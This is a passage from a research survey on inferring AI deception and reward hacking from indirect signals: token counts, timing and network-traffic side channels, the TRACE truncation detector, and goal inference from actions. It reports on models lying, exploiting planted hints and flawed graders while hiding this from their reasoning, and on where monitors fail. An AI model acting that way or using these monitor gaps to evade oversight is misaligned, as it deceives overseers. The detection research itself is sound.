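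Suppose, for a rough calculation, that about two-thirds of token counts fall between half and twice the typical count (a spread between those of the mathematics and medical questions) and that their logarithms follow a bell curve. A detector that uses only the count would then have an AUC of about 0.54 for a difference like Gemma's, 0.77 for one like GPT-OSS's and 0.88 for one like Qwen's. Even at 0.88, most flags would be false if only one answer in a hundred were a lie. An overseer who knew how long the model normally reasons about the same question would do better, because much of the spread comes from differences between questions.

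### When longer reasoning goes with honesty

Morales and colleagues controlled whether a model lied and measured how long it reasoned. In *Think Before You Lie*, Yuan, Ghandeharioun and colleagues (2026) instead controlled how long a model reasoned and measured how honest its choice was. They used dilemmas in which honesty required giving something up. In one, a manager praises you for a teammate's analysis, and correcting the mistake means losing a raise of between $1,000 and $100,000. The model had to recommend either the honest or the deceptive option, immediately or after reasoning for 1, 4, 16 or 64 sentences.

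The Gemma, Qwen and Olmo models favored honesty about 80% of the time when they had to answer at once. Reasoning first made them more honest, and longer reasoning generally helped more. Reasoning also made Gemini 3 Flash more honest, but the difference between its low, medium and high settings was negligible. People seem to do the opposite, since time pressure made them more honest in experiments that Yuan and colleagues cite.

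The two sets of results are compatible. A model that has to lie may need extra tokens to do it, while a model that is free to choose may decide against lying if it reasons for longer. The lies also differ, because the models in the dilemmas recommended deception to a user and had no secret of their own to keep. But an overseer who sees only a high token count cannot tell which situation applies, and using a threshold learned in one could lead the overseer to confuse lies with honest answers in the other.

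An observer who could read the reasoning could still miss many deceptive recommendations. Yuan and colleagues gave Gemini 3 Flash the reasoning of a Gemma model, with any part that revealed the decision cut off, and asked it to predict the recommendation. It was right for about 97% of the texts that led to an honest recommendation and about 53% of those that led to a deceptive one. The researchers describe the second figure as chance. But if these are the shares of each kind that it got right, it would catch about half of the deceptive cases and falsely flag only about 3% of the honest ones, which is far better than guessing. Many of the deceptive texts read like balanced lists of pros and cons.

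Deceptive recommendations were also less stable. When the researchers reworded a dilemma or had the model answer it again, deceptive recommendations often became honest, while honest ones rarely changed. A single reply may therefore be weak evidence of how a model usually behaves.

### Whether the reported count is right

A customer who relies on token counts must also trust the provider, which supplies the counts and has a reason to overstate them because it charges for each token. The charges can be large, as in one test of OpenAI's o3 model that used 111 million tokens and cost $66,772. Two auditing methods from 2025 address this kind of overbilling, and they are also relevant to whether an overseer can trust the count as evidence.

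The first is CoIn, which Sun, Wang and colleagues (2025) describe in the paper of the same name. It has the provider commit to its hidden reasoning without showing the text:

1. The provider divides the reasoning into blocks and turns each token and each block into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning.
2. It computes a short code, called a hash, from the embeddings for each token. It then combines these codes in pairs, and the results in pairs again, until one code remains, and gives this code to an outside auditor.
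3. The auditor asks for the embeddings of a few tokens, plus the codes needed to recompute the final one. If the provider has changed any of these tokens since it made the commitment, the result will not match.

A provider could still pad the reasoning with meaningless tokens before committing to it. CoIn therefore uses small classifiers to check whether sampled tokens fit their block and whether the block fits the answer. CoIn detected up to 94.7% of cases when fake tokens outnumbered real ones three to one, but 40.1% when the provider forged only 10% of the tokens.

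The classifiers also rejected 12.1% of honest reasoning samples in the check against the answer and 17.1% in the check against the block. Part of the reason may be that real reasoning includes digressions. Sun and colleagues gave the genuine blocks that their classifier had wrongly rejected to another language model, which also judged 36.7% of them irrelevant to the answer. If the full audit flags an honest provider, that provider has to reveal the original text to clear itself.

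CoIn needs the provider's cooperation throughout. Wang and colleagues, who developed the second method, PALACE, object that such cooperation gives little assurance if the provider controls the whole process and can choose what to expose. PALACE trains a language model to estimate the number of reasoning tokens from the prompt and the answer alone. One version came within 33% of the true number for 88% of general questions, but for only 58% to 64% of questions in mathematics, coding and medicine. Its average error ranged from about 18% to 48%. Its estimate of the total over many questions was off by only 5% to 17%, because overestimates and underestimates partly cancel. This makes it more useful for checking a bill than for judging one answer.

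PALACE also depends on the provider, because it learns from examples of complete reasoning that the provider has to release. Both teams tested their methods on reasoning texts from DeepSeek models, which are public, and not on a service that hides its reasoning.

These audits look for token counts that are too high, and CoIn samples only from the tokens the provider submits, so an overseer could not use it to detect reasoning that the provider left out. PALACE's errors on a single answer are larger than the whole difference between Gemma's truthful answers and its lies. If PALACE does find a surprisingly high count, the provider may have inflated the number, or the model may have reasoned for longer than usual, perhaps because it was constructing a lie.

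### What timing and traffic have revealed

An observer can measure response time without relying on the provider's records. Most research on response time comes from computer security, where an intruder tries to learn a user's secret. These experiments still show how much an observer can learn from a running model without being able to read its text.

Zhang and colleagues estimated the length of a reply from its total response time, then used the length to infer what kind of reply it was. Some languages need more tokens than others for the same sentence, and models that classify a text and explain their decision give longer explanations for some decisions than for others. They timed OpenAI's GPT-4o over the internet and inferred its decision correctly 74.7% of the time, though the examples in the prompt had made the difference in length larger. They also knew what task the model was doing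 and had measured its usual behavior on it beforehand.

*Whisper Leak* (McDonald and Bar Or, 2025) examines a more detailed signal, the size and arrival time of each encrypted packet in a chatbot's reply. An eavesdropper can record these because many chatbots send their replies piece by piece as they write them. McDonald and Bar Or collected this traffic from 28 models while the models answered 100 phrasings of a question about whether money laundering is legal and up to 11,716 unrelated questions. They then trained classifiers to tell the two groups apart.

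For 17 of the models, the best classifier scored above 97% on a measure that combines the share of its flags that are correct with the share of target conversations it finds. Guessing would score about 50%. Packet sizes contributed most to the classifier's score, and timing alone stayed below 79% on these models. Timing mattered more for some services that send many tokens at once. On Gemini 2.5 Pro, which sent about 18 tokens per packet, timing scored 83% and packet size scored 79%.

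McDonald and Bar Or also projected that if only one conversation in 10,000 were about money laundering, an eavesdropper could find 5% to 20% of these conversations for the same 17 models without a false alarm. They advise caution because this extrapolates from much more balanced data. Even a classifier with no false alarms on 11,716 unrelated questions could have a true false alarm rate of one in 10,000. At that rate, an eavesdropper who finds a fifth of the target conversations would get five false alarms for each correct flag. The experiment also covered only one topic. OpenAI, Mistral, Microsoft and xAI introduced defenses between August and October 2025, after the researchers had collected their data.

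An observer may be able to time a model's replies without seeing the traffic. *A Footprint-Sensitive Cross-GPU Timing Channel Through the Shared Host Memory Subsystem* (Song, Cao and colleagues, 2026) considers two customers who rent separate graphics processors (GPUs) in the same machine. The processors share the machine's main memory, so one customer's access to it slows slightly while the other's model is writing there. The first customer can use the length of these slow periods to estimate how long the model spent on each reply.

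Under good conditions, the rank correlation between estimated and actual reply length was at least 0.95 for five models from three families, where 1 means a perfect ordering. These figures count only the runs in which the method could tell where one reply ended and the next began, which was six of nine runs on the three larger models. The researchers had also set the reply lengths themselves. When a model decided when to stop, up to a limit, the correlation fell to between 0.71 and 0.80. For sorting replies into short, medium and long, the method mostly did no better than a crude measure of how busy the neighbor was.

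Song and colleagues also tried to infer whether the model had refused a request, which an overseer might want to know. They measured balanced accuracy, which weights refusals and answers equally, so guessing scores 0.5.

| Model | Inferring refusals from duration |
|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 0.5 billion parameters | 0.955 on 44 prompts |
| Qwen2.5, 14 billion parameters | 0.65 and 0.82 in two runs, third run failed |
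| Llama-3.1, 8 billion parameters | Chance in one run, two runs failed |
| Mistral, 7 billion parameters | No usable difference in duration |

The method depends on refusals being shorter than answers. Duration was therefore uninformative for Mistral, which refused only 2 of 22 prompts that should have led to refusals and answered the rest at full length.

### What blurs the timing

When Morales and colleagues ran Gemma and Qwen on their own machines, response time followed the number of reasoning tokens almost perfectly, with rank correlations of 0.97 and above 0.999. The correlation was 0.78 for GPT-OSS, which they reached through a hosting company. Morales and colleagues also report that Zhang and colleagues found correlations of at least 0.987 on local models but only 0.37 for GPT-4o over the internet. At 0.37, time accounts for only about 14% of the variation in token count.

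Several factors can obscure how many tokens a model generated and when. Network delay varies between requests. Providers may send tokens in batches, which hides the timing of each token within a batch. In simulations by McDonald and Bar Or, batches of five or more removed most of the risk for most models tested, though it remained easy to infer information from GPT-4o mini. Some services also use shortcuts that produce predictable words faster, so two replies of the same length can take different times.

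Shared hardware adds more noise because other customers' work competes for the same machine. Overlapping requests are especially hard to tell apart. Song and colleagues could not separate replies that came a second or less apart, and when a neighboring customer's model handled two requests at a time, they could make out only two periods of activity across sixty requests. They also tested a common combination of model-serving software that writes to main memory in short bursts. Under four workloads, they could not even tell whether the model was active, with AUCs of 0.495 to 0.497.

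Taking more measurements helps against random noise, as in Kocher's timing attack, but not against a baseline that drifts. In one of Song and colleagues' tests, memory access time with no neighboring activity drifted by 250 to 400 nanoseconds within a minute, while a real model on the same machine changed it by only about 6 nanoseconds. When they compared measurements from different times, the drift reduced the AUC for a strong artificial signal to 0.67. When they alternated between measuring with and without the signal and compared consecutive measurements, they could distinguish the two conditions every time. This method requires an observer who can measure both conditions moments apart and knows which is which.

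## Measuring how much reasoning an answer needed

Response times and token counts indicate how much a model wrote, but not whether its answer depended on that text. In the cube example, the model copied 24 but still wrote a full geometric argument. TRACE, a detector Wang and colleagues built for such cases, estimates how much of the written reasoning a model needed before it could give its answer.

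TRACE looks for reward hacking, in which a model earns its reward in training by exploiting a flaw in the task or the grader instead of doing the task. Some reward hacking is easy to see. Wang and colleagues mention a coding agent that looked up the solution to a programming problem in later versions of the same project. In other cases, the model exploits a flaw without mentioning it in its reasoning. *BAITBENCH* (2026), which planted optional shortcuts in machine-learning tasks, gives an idea of how often this happens. Two judges agreed that 681 runs were reward hacking. In 59.3% of these, the agent named the shortcut or questioned its own method. In another third, it mentioned only general worries, such as whether its result would hold up on new data. The rest showed no awareness of a problem or left no usable text.

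### Cutting the reasoning short

TRACE rests on the premise that exploiting a loophole is usually easier than solving the problem. MCML's *Right Answer, Wrong Reasoning* (2026), a summary from the Munich research center where two of TRACE's developers work, compares a model that exploits a loophole to a student who already knows the answer and works backward to justify it. If an examiner took the paper away after two lines and asked for the answer, this student could give it, unlike one who was still working it out.

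On simple arithmetic, honest reasoning seems to build up step by step. In *The Last Word Often Wins* (2026), researchers stopped a small Qwen 2.5 model after the first step of its reasoning on grade-school mathematics problems. At that point, it could correctly answer fewer than 5% of the problems it went on to solve.

TRACE applies the examiner's trick at several points:

1. Let the model answer a question in full, and cut its chain of thought at several percentages of its length.
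2. At each cut, add the mark that ends the reasoning and the tag that opens the answer, so that the model has to answer at once.
3. Estimate the expected reward at each cut. For mathematics, Wang and colleagues drew five answers and took the share that the grader accepted. For coding, they drew one program and took the share of tests it passed, or a full reward if it triggered a flaw in the grader.
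4. Plot the expected reward against the percentage of reasoning kept, and take the area under the curve. This area is the TRACE score. (It is unrelated to the detector AUC.)
5. Compare the score with the average score of the same model before training, and flag the answer if its score is higher.

Here are two made-up answers, with five draws at each cut.

| Share of reasoning kept | 0% | 25% | 50% | 75% | 100% |
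|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward, early curve | 0.2 | 0.8 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Reward, late curve | 0 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 1 |

If straight lines join the points, each quarter of the reasoning contributes 0.25 times the average of the rewards at its two ends:

early curve: 0.25 × (0.5 + 0.9 + 1 + 1) = 0.85

late curve: 0.25 × (0 + 0.1 + 0.4 + 0.8) = 0.325

Both answers earn the full reward in the end, and both explanations could be equally long and convincing. If the model averaged 0.45 before training, TRACE would flag the first answer and pass the second.

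Wang and colleagues use the model before training as the baseline because an overseer has no second copy known to have trained honestly. They take the baseline's average score to reflect normal effort on the easiest problems. If the trained model needs even less of its reasoning on harder problems, it is probably getting the answers some way other than by solving the problems.

### Planted loopholes

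To test TRACE, Wang and colleagues planted four loopholes and trained models, mostly small ones from the Qwen2.5 family, until they earned more reward than models trained without a loophole.

| | Loophole in the prompt | Loophole in the grader |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | The correct answer stands before the question, like a problem number | The grader also accepts any negative number |
| Coding | The prompt contains a correct program, with instructions not to use it and to admit any cheating | The grader also accepts any program containing the keyword "else" |

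The researchers then used counterfactual tests to identify which answers the models had hacked. For a loophole in the prompt, they replaced the correct hint with a wrong one and labeled the answer as hacked if the model now failed. This is stricter than removing the hint, because a model that copied the hint but could have solved the problem itself would still pass without it. For a loophole in the grader, they regraded the same answer with the flaw removed.

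The paper compared TRACE with text monitors, which are language models that read the question and the reasoning and judge whether the solution is genuine. The monitors were much larger than the models they checked, with 72 billion parameters for mathematics and 32 billion for coding.

The results are F1 scores. F1 combines precision, the share of flagged answers that are really hacked, with recall, another name for the hit rate:

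F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

A perfect detector has an F1 score of 1. But if half of the answers are hacked, a detector that flags every answer has a precision of 0.5 and a recall of 1, which gives an F1 of 0.67. A middling F1 can therefore be very weak evidence that a detector distinguishes hacked answers from the rest.

In one test, a 3-billion-parameter model trained on prompts with loopholes, then answered questions with and without the loophole. In mathematics, TRACE scored near 1.0 and the text monitor leveled off at about 0.7. In coding, TRACE scored about 0.6 and the monitor under 0.1. Depending on how many answers were hacked, flagging every answer could score close to the monitor's 0.7 in mathematics and TRACE's 0.6 in coding. In a more realistic mathematics test, only part of the training data had a loophole (about a quarter when the loophole was a hint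 and half when it was a flawed grader). TRACE's score still rose above 0.8 once the models had learned to exploit the loophole.

In mathematics, the text monitor mostly relied on logical errors. In one solution, the model calculates that a horse hopping around a chessboard can earn 2 carrots, then concludes that the maximum is 0, the number planted before the question. The coding solutions contained fewer such errors because the models wrote a sensible plan to go with the program they had copied.

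When models exploited the flawed grader in mathematics, their written reasoning showed even less sign of it. In one case, the model derived an answer of 22 and submitted −22. TRACE detected this strategy because the models already gave negative numbers when forced to answer early.

Text monitors did better when the loophole was harder to exploit. Wang and colleagues replaced a hint such as 12 with a calculation such as 3 × 3 + 3. The models took longer to learn to use this hint, and they had to write out the calculation, where the monitor could read it. Text monitoring and TRACE therefore complement each other, and TRACE is most useful for loopholes too simple to need written steps.

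### Why length alone fails

Wang and colleagues tested whether a model that saves effort by taking a shortcut also writes shorter reasoning. They followed two models through training on mathematics, one with hints in its prompts and one without. The TRACE score rose sharply when the first model began to exploit the hints and stayed flat for the second. The length of the reasoning changed in similar ways in both, so it did not show which model was cheating.

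*Detecting and Suppressing Reward Hacking with Gradient Fingerprints* (Wang, Pham and colleagues, 2026) also compared the number of characters, words and sentences in hacked and honest answers, and found no clear difference. This is probably because the reward depended only on the final answer, so a model's reward didn't increase when it dropped reasoning it no longer needed.

A model with a shortcut has less work to do, so its answer needs less of the text it writes. Models instructed to lie have extra work, and they wrote more tokens than when they told the truth. These findings are compatible because needed text and total text are different measures, but an overseer has to decide which kind of withholding to look for before interpreting either one. Wang and colleagues did not test TRACE on lies.

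### Searching for loopholes nobody knows about

A developer who suspects a flaw in the training data may not know what it is. Wang and colleagues tried to find such a flaw by using k-means, a standard clustering method, to sort a model's responses into two groups by TRACE score alone. They then gave another language model samples from both groups and asked what distinguished them. It correctly identified the answers disguised as problem numbers, but failed to do so when the researchers grouped the responses by the text monitor's verdicts instead.

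This shows that TRACE scores can separate the two kinds of answers well enough for a reader to see the pattern. It is weaker evidence that the method finds unknown loopholes, because the language model's instructions included the clue that hacked cases typically had hints at the start of the question. A developer could not provide that clue for an unknown flaw. Wang and colleagues also expect real loopholes to be subtler and harder to extract.

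### Later tests

Zhang, Liu and colleagues, an independent team, repeated the comparison in *When Confidence Rises Too Early* (September 2026). They used three models with 3 to 4 billion parameters and somewhat different loopholes. Their flawed graders accepted any number divisible by 5 in mathematics and any solution containing a "2" in coding. They also tested an open hint, a sentence that attributed the correct answer to a Stanford professor, on models that had not been trained to exploit it. The table gives the range of F1 scores across the three models. ConfLens is the team's own method.

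| | TRACE | Text monitor (GPT-4o) | ConfLens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, open hint | 0.66–0.79 | 0.63–0.66 | 0.73–0.79 |
| Mathematics, disguised hint | 0.85–0.94 | 0.59–0.62 | 0.89–0.90 |
| Mathematics, flawed grader | 0.84–0.94 | 0.60–0.62 | 0.88–0.95 |
| Coding, open hint | 0.60–0.63 | 0.59–0.63 | 0.63–0.67 |
| Coding, unexplained solution in prompt | 0.60–0.66 | 0.22–0.38 | 0.71–0.75 |
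| Coding, flawed grader | 0.61–0.74 | 0.38–0.52 | 0.73–0.80 |

The original result for mathematics holds up well, at least for hidden loopholes. In coding, TRACE is much weaker, and with an open hint it does no better than reading the text. TRACE's AUC, which does not depend on how many answers are hacked, was 0.70 to 0.95 in mathematics and 0.60 to 0.76 in coding. Zhang, Liu and colleagues suggest that coding is harder because longer answers make it difficult to tell whether a model has already settled on one. They also used labeled examples, which an overseer may not have, to choose TRACE's cutoff.

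ConfLens cuts the reasoning in the same way but measures the probabilities the model assigns to the first token of its answer, instead of grading the early answers. If nearly all the probability falls on one token, the model has probably settled on an answer. ConfLens takes 0.2 to 0.4 seconds per answer, compared with about 4 seconds for TRACE, which samples several answers at every cut.

Zhang, Liu and colleagues also tried scoring the early answers by the probability the model assigned to the correct answer. With disguised hints in mathematics, the detector's AUC was 0.95, because the hint was the correct answer. With the flawed grader it fell to 0.10, far worse than guessing, because the models settled early on numbers that were wrong but earned the reward. This is why TRACE uses the training grader, including its flaws.

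Asking the models whether their answers would pass was no substitute for measuring their reasoning, and gave an AUC of only 0.28 to 0.47 in mathematics. The models often expressed less confidence when they were using a shortcut, even though their early answers showed that they had already settled on one.

TRACE also did worse in experiments by Wang, Pham and colleagues, one of whom was the original paper's first author. They focused on the stage of training when a model has begun to exploit a loophole but still solves some problems honestly, and a developer could still step in. TRACE's F1 was at most 0.53 in the early steps in mathematics, and about 0.6 in coding and on multiple-choice logic questions, where models could earn rewards by guessing. The team's own white-box method, GRIFT, reached about 0.8 on both coding and logic. GRIFT calculates how the model's internal settings would have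 to change to make a given piece of reasoning more likely, groups answers with similar patterns, and has an expert inspect 16 examples from each group.

The same team tested whether the detectors could help repair a model. They stopped training partway, used each detector to select answers that looked honest, and trained the model further on those. In mathematics, the model then solved 37.1% of test problems without the loophole when GRIFT had selected the answers, 35.0% with TRACE and 32.0% with random selection. In coding, TRACE did no better than random selection (15.4% against 15.9%). This filtering differs from penalizing high TRACE scores during training, which Wang and colleagues expect would teach models to hide their shortcuts better.

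### What the method needs

TRACE works only if the overseer has the full reasoning text and can make the model continue from a shortened version of it. A developer can do this, but a customer who sees only a summary or a token count cannot. The model must also write some reasoning that can be cut. One small coding model learned to exploit the flawed grader without writing any, so Wang and colleagues had to exclude that model.

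Models can keep reasoning after their reasoning is cut off. Koh, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *‹/think› Doesn't Stop Reasoning*, inserted the end-of-reasoning tag partway through a model's reasoning and found that some models carried on reasoning in the space for the answer. This happened in 16% to 34% of cases on average in two of their models and in under 3% in the other two. In one model they examined more closely, it happened more often as they removed more of the reasoning. If a model does this under TRACE, an early answer may rest on more reasoning than the overseer thinks, but TRACE also inserts the tag that opens the answer, which probably leaves less room for extra reasoning.

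If the model already exploits hints before training, its average score will be too high a baseline, and TRACE will miss some later hacking. Wang and colleagues suggest setting the cutoff on a small set of problems known to have no loopholes, but they did not test this.

### When an honest answer comes early

A model may know an answer early because the question is easy. In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) forced DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS to answer early. On general-knowledge questions that mainly require recall, the forced answers matched the final ones most of the time, even at the start of the reasoning. On graduate-level science questions, they matched much less often at first, but more often as the reasoning went on. The researchers also read answers to general-knowledge questions from the internal states of models in the DeepSeek-R1 family, and found that larger models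 tended to have the answer earlier. TRACE could therefore produce more false alarms as models improve, unless the problems get harder too.

Models also differ in how early they settle on an answer. Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, left out questions that the models could answer without reasoning and located the sentence after which confidence in the answer jumped most. In a Gemma 4 model, the jump often came after only 13% to 23% of the reasoning. In a GPT-OSS model, it came after 43% to 68%. Neither case involved a planted shortcut. An overseer who used GPT-OSS as the baseline for Gemma would wrongly suspect many honest answers, so the baseline has to come from the same model.

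Even the same model's score can change for innocent reasons. In *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026) used a measure similar to TRACE to test how much a model's answers depended on its reasoning before and after ordinary training on 40 kinds of puzzles. The dependence fell in 19 of them, although the researchers had planted no loophole. On many of the puzzles where the reasoning mattered little, the model learned about as well when it trained without any reasoning. In the TRACE experiments, by contrast, the scores of honestly trained models stayed flat or fell. A rise in the score after training is therefore better evidence of a loophole when the problems require written steps.

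An early answer can also be a sign of poor reasoning. *Committed Before Reasoning* (2026) describes a model that settles on an answer suggested by surface features of the question, then writes mostly sound reasoning but doesn't use it. *Understanding and Mitigating Premature Confidence for Better LLM Reasoning* (2026) reports more flaws in the reasoning when a model was confident early, even among correct answers. An overseer might want to know about such cases, but they do not show that the model exploited anything.

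The cleanest baseline is the same question without the shortcut. In *Self-Commitment Latency*, Shen, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave a small Qwen model 50 grade-school mathematics problems, each with and without the answer as a hint. They measured how far into its reasoning the model's forced answers began to agree with its final answer. This typically happened after 3% of the reasoning with the hint and 73% without it. As a detector, this measure had an AUC of 0.88, and the model settled later without the hint in 43 of the 50 pairs. Some easy problems produced ties because the model settled early both times. The comparison needs no grader, but the researchers could make it only because they knew what the shortcut was and could remove it.

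## Inferring goals and beliefs from actions

TRACE and similar methods need the text of an agent's reasoning. An overseer without that text can still watch what the agent does, such as which files it opens or which route it takes through a task. People often infer one another's goals from such choices, and researchers have developed formal methods for inferring a machine's goals from its actions.

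### Scoring candidate goals

Goal recognition is the task of working out which of several candidate goals an agent is pursuing, usually from only the first part of its actions. For each candidate, the observer asks how likely an agent with that goal would be to act this way. Bayes' rule then combines the answers:

P(goal | actions) ∝ P(goal) × P(first action | goal) × P(second action | goal) × …

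The symbol ∝ means "is proportional to," and each probability also depends on the situation the agent was in at that moment.

The accuracy of the inference depends on how well the observer understands what an agent with a given goal would do. Many methods assume that the agent takes the best available route. Elhadad, Meneguzzi and Mirsky (2026), in *GRAIL*, describe a case where this assumption fails. A person leaves home for either a grocery store in the northeast or a workplace in the southeast. Two routes to the store are equally quick, but this person prefers the one that starts north and passes through a park. If the person sets off east, an observer who assumes only that people take the quickest route learns nothing about the destination, because going east suits both. An observer who knows about this preference would think the workplace more likely. Suppose the person starts east on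 10% of trips to the store and 80% of trips to work, and makes both trips equally often. The probability that the person is going to work is then 0.8 / (0.8 + 0.1), or 89%.

GRAIL learns such habits from examples. For each candidate goal, it uses recordings of an agent pursuing that goal to train a policy, which is a rule that predicts the next action in any situation. It then compares a new series of actions with each policy's predictions and picks the goal whose policy has the smallest average squared error.

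Elhadad and colleagues tested this in a simulated grid with two goals and an agent that had a favorite route to each. GRAIL identified the goal every time from the first 20% to 40% of the path. An older method, which works out how to reach each goal itself, had an F1 score of 0.3 to 0.5. A harder test had six goals and an agent that made pointless turns before every move. From the first 30% of the path, three versions of GRAIL scored 0.77 to 0.84, and the older method scored 0.57. The older method did better in some tests in which the agent took the shortest path. The grid experiments used only three test paths per goal.

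GRAIL would be difficult to use on an agent that withholds its goal. The observer has to list the candidate goals in advance, so GRAIL, like the Concealed Information Test, cannot find something that nobody suspects. It also requires recordings of the agent pursuing each goal, and an agent that hides a goal will not provide labeled examples. An overseer could train a model organism to have the suspected goal and record its behavior instead, but it might not behave like the agent.

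A few actions may also fit every candidate goal equally well. *Zero-Shot Goal Recognition with Large Language Models* (2026) describes a language model observing an agent rearrange lettered blocks. In one case, the model concluded that a single action did not favor any goal, and it gave all of them the same likelihood. In another, the agent picked up block A, put it on S and put C on top, and the model favored the goal in which these blocks form a tower.

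### Many goals fit the same actions

Inverse reinforcement learning infers a reward function from behavior, without needing a short list of candidate goals. A reward function assigns numbers to situations and actions. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a program is given this function and looks for the behavior that produces the most reward over time. Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, characterized all the reward functions for which a given behavior is optimal, and there are infinitely many of them.

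Some of this ambiguity is harmless. For example, doubling every reward does not change which behavior is best. But suppose a delivery robot always drives down the same corridor to the same charging station. Its reward might come from charging, from being in that corner of the building, or from being close to a computer it is not supposed to access. It might even get the same reward whatever it does, which would make every behavior optimal. Watching another thousand trips would not rule out any of these reward functions, because every trip is compatible with all of them.

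A hidden fact is identifiable if perfect data of a given kind would determine it uniquely. The robot's reward function is not identifiable from its trips down the corridor. (Power readings have the same problem, since different computations can draw the same power.)

Different goals can lead to the same actions, but this does not matter to someone who only wants to copy the agent. *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Abbeel and Ng, 2004) showed that a program can learn to perform nearly as well as an expert, judged by the expert's own reward function, without recovering that function. The ambiguity matters more to an overseer who suspects a hidden goal, because goals that lead to the same actions today may lead to different ones when circumstances change.

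An overseer can use this by changing the circumstances. Moving the charging station would show whether the robot follows it or keeps driving to the old corner. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026), Arghal, Chen and colleagues discuss earlier work which found that an observer who can design the agent's environments can in principle identify its goal. But the result holds only if the agent always acts optimally and generalizes perfectly to new environments, which they consider unlikely for language models.

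The observer can also narrow the possibilities by assuming what the agent might care about. In *Cognitive Models Can Reveal Interpretable Value Trade-offs in Language Models*, Murthy, Zhao and colleagues (2025) asked models what a speaker would say about, for example, someone's cake. The prompt gave the speaker's true opinion in stars and offered eight replies. The researchers assumed the choice depends on a wish to inform, a wish to be kind and a wish to appear to balance the two in a certain way, then calculated how much weight on each wish best explained the models' choices.

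When the experimenters instructed the models to be informative or to be kind, the weights shifted accordingly, so the method can detect goals that they already know about. But it can only assign weight to the motives it starts with. If a model praised a bad cake for some other purpose, the method might attribute the praise to kindness.

### Motivations and beliefs of role-playing agents

Starace and Soule (2026), in *Behavioral Inference at Scale*, measured how much an observer can learn from behavior when data is plentiful and the true answers are known. They had Llama 3.1-8B play characters in a text-based dungeon on a 10-by-10 grid. Each character had one of 36 profiles, which paired one of four motivations (wealth, safety, wanderlust or speed) with one of nine belief systems from the game Dungeons & Dragons. Each belief system combines an attitude to morality (good, neutral or evil) with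 an attitude to rules (lawful, neutral or chaotic).

The agent had to find the exit while staying in character. It came across objects it could take or leave, such as a golden idol that was valuable but heavy enough to slow it down. It also faced dilemmas, such as whether to help an officer with a corrupt scheme in return for power.

Starace and Soule kept only episodes in which the agent earned at least 70% of the available points for acting in character. Further filtering left 10,338 episodes, averaging about 116 steps each. They trained classifiers on 70% of these episodes, used 15% to choose between versions of the classifiers, and tested on the remaining 15%.

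| | Motivation | Belief system |
|---|---|---|
| Possible answers | 4 | 9 |
| Accuracy by chance | 25% | 11% |
| Accuracy from behavior | 98–100% | 34.0% |
| Initial uncertainty | 2.00 bits | 3.17 bits |
| Mutual information between the true answer and the classifier's guess | 1.95 bits | 0.52 bits |

The classifiers recovered nearly all the information about the characters' motivations but only about a sixth of it about their belief systems. Starace and Soule attribute this to how directly each one affects behavior. A character that wants wealth keeps taking valuable objects, but several belief systems can lead to the same action. A lawful good character may help a stranger out of duty, a neutral good one out of compassion, a lawful neutral one because the rules require it, and a true neutral one to maintain a balance.

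The classifier correctly identified evil characters in 43.0% of cases on average, compared with 30.5% for good and 28.4% for neutral ones, because harming and betraying others is consistent with fewer belief systems. Chaotic evil was the easiest to recognize, at 59.4%, and lawful neutral the hardest, at 23.2%. The classifier often labeled ambiguous behavior "true neutral," and only 23% of those labels were correct.

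More revealing situations helped only a little. Raising the share of squares with dilemmas from 30% to 81% increased the accuracy of an older type of classifier from 19.2% to 23.0%. The best classifier of that type reached 24%, while a transformer, the kind of network behind language models, reached 34.0%. A better classifier might do better still, so the 0.52 bits are a lower limit on what the behavior reveals. An overseer could also combine many episodes from one agent, which Starace and Soule did not test. As with Kocher's timings, this would help only where the belief systems lead to different behavior on average.

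The belief systems were roles, and the model did not always act them out. In one example, a warden offers a chaotic evil character power over prisoners in return for helping to abuse them. The character reports the abuse to the authorities, and this response receives 0.9 out of 1 for staying in character under the scoring rule. Starace and Soule say that such behavior is widespread in their data and probably comes from Llama's safety training. Some of the classifier's errors may therefore be due to characters that did not behave as their labels suggest.

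The motivations, however, may have been unusually easy to recognize. The agents had blunt instructions, such as "If it has value, you must have it," and the dungeon contained objects designed to test them. The classifiers also received text, including the agents' questions about each room, though adding these questions did not improve the older type of classifier.

The results also depended on which model played the characters. Starace and Soule applied the same classifiers, without retraining, to three other models with the same 36 profiles.

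| Model playing the characters | Motivation | Belief system |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1-8B (used in training) | 100% | 34.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 59% | 16.4% |
| Mistral-7B | 60% | 21.5% |
| Llama 3.3-70B | 64% | 11.4% |

The classifiers still recognized the desire for wealth almost every time, but they recognized the desire for safety in only 6% to 21% of cases. For Llama 3.3-70B, the belief classifier labeled 99% of episodes lawful good. Another language model, which was not told which model had produced the role-play, rated Llama's among the most faithful to its characters. But Llama's questions averaged about 40 words, compared with 14 for the original model, so the classifier may have failed because the style was unfamiliar.

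A classifier retrained on each model might do better. But an overseer who trains a classifier on model organisms and applies it to a different model could get similarly poor results, and nothing in the output would reveal the problem.

### Predicting an agent in a new situation

An overseer may care more about what an agent will do next than about what it believes. In *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) work out mathematically how much an agent's behavior in one setting reveals about its choices in another. They assume the agent has an internal model of the world and picks the action with the best expected result under that model. They also assume the model correctly predicts the effects of the agent's actions in the first setting, a condition they call grounding. The observer has unlimited data on the actions and their results but cannot see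 the model.

Their example is a medical AI that chooses between two treatments, 0 and 1. Patients come in five equally common types that neither the AI nor the observer can tell apart, and two of the types have high blood pressure. A hospital wants to use the AI for patients who also take a second drug, which fixes everyone's blood pressure at the high level. The table shows two internal models the AI might have. In each cell, the first result is for treatment 0 and the second is for treatment 1.

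| Patient type | Usual blood pressure | Results at usual blood pressure (both models) | Model A, blood pressure fixed high | Model B, blood pressure fixed high |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | High | fails, works | fails, works | fails, works |
| 2 | Normal | fails, works | fails, fails | works, fails |
| 3 | Normal | works, fails | fails, works | works, fails |
| 4 | High | works, works | works, works | works, works |
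| 5 | Normal | fails, fails | fails, works | works, fails |
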